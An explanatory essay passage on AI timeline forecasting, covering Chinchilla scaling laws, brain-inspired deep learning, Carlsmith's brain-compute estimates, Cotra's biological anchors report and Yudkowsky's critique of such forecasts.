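Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models. On their figures, a tenfold increase should go into a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much data. DeepMind researchers revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their formula for the loss, with constants as given in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), is:

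L = 1.693 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.693 is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and dataset, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, since each token requires roughly six operations per parameter.

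DeepMind tested the formula by building Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its earlier Gopher, on a similar budget of compute. *EfficientLLM* (2025) gives the sizes of both, and the rest follows from the formula:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
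| Penalty for finite model | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted loss | 1.967 | 1.920 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss, but its larger dataset lowers it by more than twice as much. In practice, Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, later refitted the formula and got somewhat different constants. These still give Chinchilla a lower predicted loss than Gopher, but the gap is little more than half as large.

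The exponents in the formula are small, so even when developers divide the compute well, a tenfold increase removes only about 30% of the avoidable loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that a scaling law is a local empirical fit, not a theorem, and that its slope can differ under different conditions. Loss measures how well a model predicts text. Developers could use the formula to forecast the loss of a model ten times larger before building it, but not to determine what the model would be able to do or what loss would amount to general AI. Even so, the laws tied progress in software to compute and data rather than to future discoveries in neuroscience.

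### What deep learning took from the brain

A defender of the blueprint claim can reply that deep learning is itself a copy of the brain, most clearly in its artificial neurons. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and switches on when the total passes a threshold, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s could learn by adjusting its weights. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), these models left out the spikes, the changing voltages and the feedback among real neurons. The omissions later made networks easier to train by backpropagation.

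Convolution, which AlexNet relied on, also has roots in biology. A convolutional network checks every position in an image for the same small pattern, such as an edge. Kunihiko Fukushima built an early version in 1980, drawing on Hubel and Wiesel's studies of cat vision, and LeCun and others later trained similar networks with backpropagation. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes convolution as well founded in biology but finds no such origin for backpropagation. Bartunov and colleagues point out, however, that convolution needs many units to have exactly the same weights, and that there is no evidence that neurons do this. Engineers took the idea of small detectors spread over the visual field from the brain, and added weight sharing to save memory and data.

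Reinforcement learning came largely from psychologists' studies of how animals learn by trial and error. Temporal difference learning, the version Legg expected the brain to use, had been published by 1988. In 1997 neuroscientists showed that it matched the firing of cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. So the experts who told Legg that they largely understood the brain's reinforcement learning had recognised in the brain an algorithm that computer scientists already had. Attention takes its name from psychology, and some early versions imitated how eyes move around a scene, but the transformer's version is closer to looking up an entry in a table.

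Krizhevsky and colleagues included a step in AlexNet modelled on lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, and it lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points. They also chose a simpler formula for each unit's output to speed up training, and it let a small test network reach a given accuracy six times faster. Most later networks kept the formula and dropped the inhibition step.

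In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind who trained as a neuroscientist, and three colleagues argued that neuroscience and AI researchers should work together more closely. They thought the brain could inspire new algorithms and validate existing ones, since a method the brain uses is more likely to belong in a general AI. One of their examples was DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, which stores its experiences and learns from them again later, much as the hippocampus seems to replay recent events during rest. But they did not think engineers had to use biologically plausible methods, because what matters in engineering is whether a method works.

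Their examples are good evidence that ideas from the brain have helped AI, but they do not support the blueprint claim, because most of those ideas were decades old when deep learning took off in 2012.

### Convolution against a larger dataset

In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google roughly measured how much one of these borrowed ideas, convolution, helps. They cut each picture into small squares and fed them to a transformer as if they were words in a sentence. This vision transformer had almost none of the built-in knowledge of images that convolution provides, and had to learn even the arrangement of the squares from examples.

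When trained on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, the vision transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million pictures it roughly caught up. With about 300 million, its largest version labelled 88.6% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, against 87.5% for a leading convolutional network trained on the same pictures, and took about a quarter of the computing time to train.

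Convolution, an idea borrowed from the cat's visual system, helped when training pictures were scarce. With enough pictures, the network could learn whatever structure it needed, and the built-in assumption became a slight handicap. Someone with only a million pictures would still have been better off with convolution. The experiment tested only one borrowed structure on one kind of task.

### Learning rules closer to the brain's

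Backpropagation may be the part of deep learning that owes least to the brain, so a more brain-like rule might work better. Bartunov and colleagues tested several such rules on ImageNet. They used networks in which each unit takes input from a small area of the image but shares no weights with other units, since shared weights are not biologically realistic. One rule, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random connections, which don't have to match the forward weights. Another, target propagation, trains a separate set of connections to compute what each layer should have produced.

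Networks trained with backpropagation got their top choice of label wrong on 71.4% of the test pictures. The error rate was 93.1% for feedback alignment and 98.3% to 99.4% for the versions of target propagation, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. All of these rules had done much better on small datasets. Bartunov and colleagues warned against concluding that the alternatives to backpropagation could never work, because researchers had spent years adapting networks to backpropagation and hardly any time adapting them to the other rules.

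Later work partly supported this warning. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) tested a rule in which the return connections copy only the sign (positive or negative) of each forward weight, and it came within a few percentage points of backpropagation on ImageNet. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a type of network from neuroscience in which each layer predicts the activity of the next. They nudged the network's output towards the right answer and then away from it, let the activity settle each time, and adjusted the weights according to the difference between the two settled states. Their ten-layer network missed the correct label in its top five guesses on 13.2% of pictures, compared with 12.2% with backpropagation.

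This is the first result of its kind at that scale, and it came 14 years after AlexNet. The method also approximates the adjustments that backpropagation would make, and it matches them more closely as the nudge gets smaller. Al Mubasher and Awad reviewed the field in August 2026 and found no rule without any error signals that matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet or in a large language model. They suggest that hardware is partly responsible. GPUs are good at the large blocks of identical arithmetic that backpropagation uses, but bad at the sparse local updates that a brain seems to make. A different kind of chip might favour different rules, so the record does not prove that backpropagation is the best method in principle.

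Meanwhile, neuroscientists have begun to borrow from AI. In *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, Whittington and Bogacz describe models in which networks of realistic neurons approximate backpropagation by changing each connection according to the activity of the two cells it joins. They also report that an older idea, learning from a single error signal broadcast to the whole brain, is slow and works less well as networks grow. According to Yuan's *New Hinton Nature Paper Revisits Backpropagation* (2020), Timothy Lillicrap, Hinton and colleagues argued that year that evolution would probably have favoured getting close to the adjustments that backpropagation computes. Researchers have since looked for cells that signal errors, and *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* cites such responses in people, monkeys, mice and birds. Nobody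 has yet shown that the cortex uses these signals to run anything like full backpropagation.

Some forecasters think that knowing whether the brain uses something like backpropagation is important for predicting when advanced AI will arrive. *Brains and backprop*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this as a test of whether the brain has a "secret sauce" that AI lacks. If the brain does use something similar, AI researchers already have its main learning method. If not, the brain may have a better one, though AI could still advance without it, as it did between 2012 and 2026.

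### Networks that came to resemble brains

Trained networks often resemble brains in ways that nobody designed. For *Performance-Optimized Hierarchical Models Predict Neural Responses in Higher Visual Cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys looking at pictures and showed the same pictures to artificial networks. They then fitted a simple formula to predict each neuron's response from the activity inside a network, and tested it on new pictures. Networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted the neurons' responses better, although their training used no brain data.

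Similar results followed for language. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023), Antonello, Vaidya and Huth used language models to predict the brain scans of people listening to stories. The predictions improved steadily with the logarithm of the model's size, from 125 million parameters to 30 billion. If this trend continued without limit, it might suggest that larger models were converging on the brain's own method.

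In vision, the match between artificial networks and the brain's neurons seems to level off as the networks are scaled up. Gokce and Schrimpf, in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2025), compared more than 600 models under controlled conditions. As models and datasets grew, the models' behaviour on recognition tasks became steadily more like that of people and monkeys, but their ability to predict the activity of neurons improved at first and then stopped improving, whatever the type of network.

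Some reported resemblances also depend on choices the researchers made. Several teams had reported that networks trained to navigate develop units like grid cells, the neurons that help animals keep track of where they are. When researchers at MIT trained more than 11,000 such networks, the grid-like units appeared only under very specific constraints that real brains do not have, according to Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain*.

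A genuine resemblance between a trained network and the brain does not support the blueprint claim, because researchers can only find it once they have a network that does the task. The resemblance may arise because both systems face the same problem. Any system that recognises objects in natural light benefits from detecting edges early in its processing, just as birds and aeroplanes both have curved wings because the same aerodynamics apply to both. Such findings give neuroscientists working models to experiment on, but they could not have made AlexNet or the transformer arrive sooner.

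### What took the place of the blueprint

Deep learning researchers found a substitute for everything on Bostrom's 1998 list of what an engineer would need from the brain. Backpropagation was the learning rule. Engineers replaced the infant brain's initial structure with simple, repetitive designs that they could enlarge, and let training fill in the detail. Photographs and text from the internet provided the input. Legg's 2009 guess that machine learning would replace the cortex within ten years was about right, although he named different methods from the ones that succeeded.

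Because neural networks learn from data, nobody had to know in advance how to recognise a cat or translate a sentence. The knowledge ends up in the weights, and the people who train a network often can't explain what it has learned any better than neuroscientists can explain the cortex.

This progress took enormous amounts of data and compute. Someone who heard and read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, more than 4,000 times as many. The brain evidently learns language from far fewer examples, helped by its other senses and any structure it inherits, so knowing its design might still be useful. Training compute also grew, from about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the larger translation model of 2017 to about 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla in 2022, some 25,000 times as much.

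Forecasters who accepted this evidence no longer had to guess when neuroscientists would understand the cortex. They now had to estimate how much training compute would be enough for general AI, and they could not get that number from the scaling laws.

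## 2020: From the brain's computing power to the cost of training

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, published two reports that tried to estimate AI's computing needs from the brain. Joseph Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, estimated how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's abilities. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used the result to estimate how much computation it would take to train a system that runs on that much computing power, and when someone could pay for it. Both projects grew partly out of discussions with Dario Amodei, an adviser to the foundation who had worked on the scaling laws at OpenAI.

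### A budget that is large enough

Moravec and Kurzweil had looked for the speed at which a computer becomes equivalent to a brain. Carlsmith found that "equivalent" could mean several different things, each with its own problems. He compared his task to planning a brick bridge beside an existing steel one. Nobody can say how many bricks are equivalent to the steel bridge, but an engineer can work out how many would be enough to do the same job, without knowing whether fewer would do.

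Carlsmith therefore looked for a FLOP/s budget big enough to do any mental task the brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts, including Anders Sandberg, Robin Hanson and Jared Kaplan, and used four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells.
- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up to the whole.
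- The limit method derives a ceiling from the brain's energy use.
- The communication method infers computing power from how much information the brain moves around. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and had not checked its estimates.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method. He reasoned that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

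The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thought a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. So between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. In the simplest models, each arrival adds one number to the receiving neuron's total, which takes about 1 FLOP. He allowed up to 100 FLOP in case the real effect is more complicated:

- Low end: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
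- High end: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The top of that range would be enough to run equations that track the electrical currents behind each spike, which is more detail than he expected many computational neuroscientists to think necessary.

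Most of the difference from Bostrom's upper limit comes from the firing rate. With one signal per second at each synapse instead of 100, his calculation would give 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

Carlsmith's estimate is less secure on learning and on signals between cells other than ordinary spikes. He thought the computing power needed for learning, which changes the synapses, would probably fit within the same range, partly because many of those changes are slow. He judged that the other signals, such as electric fields and chemicals that spread beyond the synapse, would add little, because each is slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than ordinary spikes.

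The true requirement could be above or below the range. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues built a deep network that imitates a single neuron, and using such networks to model the whole brain might take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But the requirement could also be lower. Neurons are noisy and many seem to do the same job, so modelling each one may be wasteful. An engineer might also find a more efficient design, since evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

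### Checks against working programs

For the functional method, Carlsmith returned to Moravec's retina estimate. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he objected that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It can also anticipate motion, signal that something expected is missing, and adjust to different lighting. Researchers had since trained deep networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells, and he estimated that matching a whole retina this way would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with Moravec's figure of 10⁹.

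The whole brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, while scaling up the estimates based on deep networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treated the higher range as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range was too low, because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

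He also based an estimate on the visual cortex. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching them would take 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex holds roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count would give only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex does much more than classify images, and such networks still make mistakes that people don't. Any correction for these differences is largely a guess.

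### A ceiling from 20 watts

The limit method uses a result from physics called Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

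This becomes a limit on FLOP/s only if a computer needs no more than one FLOP for every bit the brain erases. That is plausible, because a FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so with 16-bit numbers it discards 16 bits. But physics does not guarantee it. Planets moving around a star erase almost no information, yet a computer can use many FLOP to predict their positions. Carlsmith did not think the method was conclusive, but he found related arguments persuasive, and his other methods mostly gave lower numbers.

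The ceiling is also very loose. Merkle's 1989 energy estimate was about three million times lower, mainly because a real nerve impulse uses 1.7 million times as much energy as Landauer's minimum.

### The result and the neuroscience behind it

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He warned that these were back-of-the-envelope figures and that neuroscientists had no consensus on them. He also thought that the experts who agreed to talk to him might lean towards low estimates.

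The mechanistic method relies on neuroscience both for a count of neurons and for a judgement about which details of a cell a model can leave out. Neuroscientists cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs in a living, behaving animal, and often don't know what task a group of cells is performing. These gaps in knowledge account for much of the range. Uncertainty about the effect of a single spike contributes a factor of 100, and the 10²¹ scenario comes from a different view of what one neuron does.

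So using the brain to measure computing power requires some of the knowledge needed to copy it, but far less. Carlsmith needed to know what signals cells pass to one another, but not how those signals produce thought. A mistake in his neuroscience would make a forecast wrong, but it would not delay the building of any machine.

### From running compute to training compute

In 2020 ten graphics chips costing about $100,000 in total could perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If Carlsmith's best guess was right, many laboratories already had enough computing power to run a program with human abilities. In that case, as in Legg's forecast, forecasters could not use the computing power needed to run such a program to predict when the next step would come.

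Training compute was still far below any threshold. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra pictured this as economic growth rising from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%.

Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. She then estimated when falling prices, larger budgets and better algorithms would let a single project afford it. Epoch AI, in a 2022 guide to the report, justifies the focus on compute by citing the scaling laws and the fact that old deep-learning methods succeeded only years later. Training one enormous model is also a crude way to reach transformative AI, so the date when it becomes possible might serve as a soft upper bound, since cleverer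 methods could get there sooner.

The brain enters the forecast as proof that general intelligence is possible with a certain amount of computation. But it is unclear what counts as "training" a brain. It could mean the learning a person does in one lifetime, or the whole of evolution. Cotra used six hypotheses, called biological anchors, and gave each a probability of being the best guide:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
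|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Model of roughly brain size, examples lasting seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's running compute, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Model of roughly brain size, examples lasting hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
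| Long-horizon neural network | Model of roughly brain size, examples lasting weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The table follows Cotra's original. Epoch AI's guide reverses the weights of the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors and gives slightly different medians.

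### One neural network anchor, step by step

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight between them. All three use the same formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which is about three or four words for a language model. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of examples the model needs, each one horizon long. The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight.

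Cotra started from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied by ten, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. This gives a running compute of F = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

**Parameters.** Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter per input. Cotra expected a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second. These ranges give between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She chose a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives P ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than her figure for the synapses in a human brain.

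As an illustration, Cotra used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With these values the model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ training examples, or about two per parameter.

The medium horizon ranges from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The midpoint of the range is about 32,000 seconds, or 8.8 hours.

**Total.** 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

Cotra's median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of this. She gave every input a wide probability distribution and took the median of the combined results, which need not equal the product of the central values. At the 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar she considered optimistic for 2020, that much computation would have cost $300 quadrillion. The model would also need about 650 billion years of subjective experience, which would require running a great many copies much faster than human speed.

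The brain figure enters Cotra's formula twice, because a model with a larger F also has a larger P and so needs more examples. If Carlsmith's estimate were ten times too low, training would take about 60 times as much compute. A tenfold error in Moravec's brain figure changed his requirement only tenfold.

Cotra used the same formula to explain why nobody had trained a model to learn new video games as fast as people do. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, running at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million, more than the skill was worth. The report lists 10¹¹ parameters in this calculation, which would give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but its stated answer matches the 3 × 10⁹ parameters mentioned just before.

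### How long an example must last

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought any value from one second to several years was plausible, a far wider range than Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power. Nothing in Carlsmith's report could narrow her range, because the horizon length depends on the task and the training method.

The case for a long horizon rests on how slowly machines learned. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, while a professional needs a few years. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning method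 by hand, and thought they would more likely have to find it by meta-learning, which means training a model on the task of learning itself. Evolution seems to have improved animals' ability to learn by selecting over generations that lasted months or years. If meta-learning required the same kind of selection, developers might have to watch each model learn for that long before they could tell which was better.

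There are several ways this could turn out to be unnecessary:

- People could judge immediately whether an action is likely to pay off later, much as parents praise children for brushing their teeth.
- A model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together.
- The long-range part of a skill might be simple, so that the model needs few long examples to learn it. OpenAI's program for the game Dota beat strong players with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a match lasts about 20.

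In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggests that a model that has learned to write a good next sentence might write a whole essay by repeating the step, without ever training on complete essays. He reported that the technical reviewers of Cotra's method disputed its assumptions about horizons, meaning how long the training tasks must be, more than any other part. He thought Cotra had erred on the side of expecting long horizons.

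A small model of Cotra's shows how much depends on this judgement. Suppose a fixed share of the training data goes to skills that play out over a second, the same share of what remains goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. Nobody in 2020 knew the right share. A share of 80% gives an average horizon of about 15 minutes, while a share of 20% gives 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long.

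Researchers later tested part of the formula on reinforcement learning. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that training compute still followed a power law in model size, with an exponent similar to the one Cotra had assumed, and that the multiplier varied greatly between environments. These results support the form of the equation but do not settle which horizon a transformative model would need.

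### The lifetime anchor and its two adjustments

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, and got 10²⁴ FLOP. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP in 2019, so this amount was already feasible. She then raised the estimate twice, which brought the anchor's median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

Cotra first multiplied the estimate by 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. One reason for the increase was that GPT-3 and AlphaStar had already used about 100 and 10,000 human lifetimes of experience, respectively. Another was that babies may start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what a face looks like. Human inventions also typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought training was more like making something than running it.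 The adjusted median was 10²⁷.

Her second adjustment accounted for the fact that nobody had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and a company that expected to transform the economy would have paid much more. She therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts between 10²³ and 10²⁷, by less towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸. It removed about 10% from the short-horizon anchor and hardly affected the others.

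The evidence that machines learn less efficiently than people depends on the learning method. If engineers discovered and copied the brain's method, the original figure of 10²⁴ would be a more natural guide. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, discusses the anchor in this case and considers how much engineering and training it would take to turn a newly discovered brain-like algorithm into general AI. Someone who believes the blueprint claim therefore has a reason to expect training to need little computation once the brain's principles are known, but still cannot say when they will be discovered.

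### The genome and evolution

The genome anchor keeps the brain's running compute and a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but limits the model to 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through short genomes that produce large brains, which is a much smaller search than searching through large brains directly.

Taken literally, this would require engineers to understand how the genome directs the brain's development, or to invent something equally compact. Myers had accused Kurzweil of taking that knowledge for granted, and Cotra doubted that researchers could obtain it quickly. She found it more plausible to treat the size of the genome as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training has to use long examples. The video-game example counted against both versions. If the cost of meta-learning depended on the size of the genome, training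 a machine to learn games as quickly as people do would have cost under $3 million, but nobody had made such a machine.

The evolution anchor counts all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago, or 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive at any time, and she assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. The total is:

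10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The choice of such a small animal matters less than it may seem, because these animals are so numerous. Cotra estimates that all the people now alive have a combined computing power of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than that of the worms.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt later checked the figure by estimating how much energy animals could have used. Converting that energy into FLOP at the efficiency of the human brain and of the human body gave upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰, both a little below Cotra's median. They put the physical limit from Landauer's principle four to six orders of magnitude higher, at around 10⁴⁵.

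Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. AlphaStar's training used as much computation as the nematodes in her calculation perform in a hundredth of a second, yet it could do more than any animal with so short an evolutionary history. Developers could also avoid some of evolution's waste by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability. However, the count leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world the animals live in, which Cotra assumed would probably be less than the animals themselves require. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts this assumption for anchors whose training resembles today's but finds it much harder to defend for evolution. The 10⁴¹ figure is therefore not a strict upper limit.

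### Choosing the weights

Cotra's default was the long-horizon anchor, which assumes no shortcut for learning long-range skills. She gave an 80% chance that this anchor or one requiring less computation would work, though she could see how somebody might argue for a probability of one third. She used her judgement to divide the 80% among these anchors. The medium-horizon anchor got the largest share because she expected shortcuts to reduce the horizon from months to hours or days, but not to seconds.

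The weights depend little on facts about the brain because, apart from the lifetime and evolution anchors, the hypotheses differ mainly in how long the training examples must be and how many of them a network needs. Epoch AI's guide notes that the neural network anchors do not correspond to any biological process. These anchors estimate the compute needed to train a model as good as the brain, not the compute that trained the brain. They take the size of the model from the brain and their other inputs from deep learning.

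### From FLOP to a date

Cotra made three assumptions to turn the compute requirement into dates. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which would grow by 3% a year. Better algorithms would halve the compute requirement roughly every two to three years, up to a limit on the total reduction that depended on the anchor. This was slower than the measured progress in image recognition, where efficiency had improved 44-fold in about six years.

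The table applies these assumptions to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, with algorithms halving the requirement every 2.5 years from 2020:

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP it buys | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 4.7 × 10³² |
| 2045 | 1 × 10²⁰ | about $440 billion | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 2.9 × 10³¹ |

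In 2025 the largest project can buy about one 19-millionth of the compute needed for the training run. By 2045 its budget is 440 times larger, computation is 256 times cheaper, and better algorithms need 1/256 as much of it, so the project can afford the run from about 2044. If algorithms could improve only 100-fold in total, the date would be about 2051.

Cotra made this calculation for the whole distribution of each anchor and combined the results using the weights. According to Epoch AI, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. Karnofsky gives slightly later dates, with more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055.

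The chance of transformative AI stays well below 100% even by 2100 for two reasons. First, Cotra assumed that if none of the anchors was enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century. Second, the evolution anchor is hard to reach. In 2100, a project spending 1% of GDP, about $2 trillion, could buy about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP at the model's lowest price, and algorithms would have to improve more than 40,000-fold for that to reach the evolution anchor.

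At the growth rates in the table, a tenfold error in the brain figure moves the date by about five years while budgets are growing quickly, and by about seven once they reach the limit. Changing the horizon by a factor of 1,000, the gap between neighbouring neural network anchors, moves the date by 8 to 12 years. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra had spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on the growth rates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the growth rates later proved too low.

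Cotra expected the forecast to be most useful for the middle decades of the century. She thought its probabilities for the first few years were too high, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could delay a project that could already afford the compute. She thought its probabilities for dates more than 50 years ahead were too low, because by then researchers would probably have found routes to transformative AI that did not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

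## 2021 to 2022: The dispute over whether the brain estimate says anything about dates

Cotra's report derived a date from the brain's computing power. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that no forecast of this kind can work. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary conversation in which he argues with Moravec in 1988, an unnamed person on the internet in about 2006, and Open Philanthropy in 2020. The person on the internet thinks Moravec was wrong to count the computation that runs a brain, and instead counts the roughly 10⁴³ operations that evolution used to produce one. Open Philanthropy bases its estimate on training a neural network instead of on evolution. Yudkowsky tells all three that choosing a better biological quantity does not help.

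### The requirement falls as knowledge grows

In Yudkowsky's account, the date of general AI depends on the computing power available each year, on how much people know about intelligence and algorithms, and on how much computing power is enough at each level of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, the computing power required falls while the supply rises, and general AI becomes possible when the two meet. Forecasters can plot the supply, but they can't say when it will meet the requirement, because nobody has a good measure of the knowledge and almost nobody knows anything about how the requirement depends on it.

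He illustrates this with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would be destroyed without knowing the current minimum.

The brain shows only how much computing power evolution's methods required, and Yudkowsky was confident that skilled engineers could manage with less. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does at a glance takes no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, which is an advantage because a fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one, but a parallel machine cannot always imitate a sequential one. This is a good reason to think a design that needs less computing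 power exists, but, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, it does not help anyone predict when engineers will find it.

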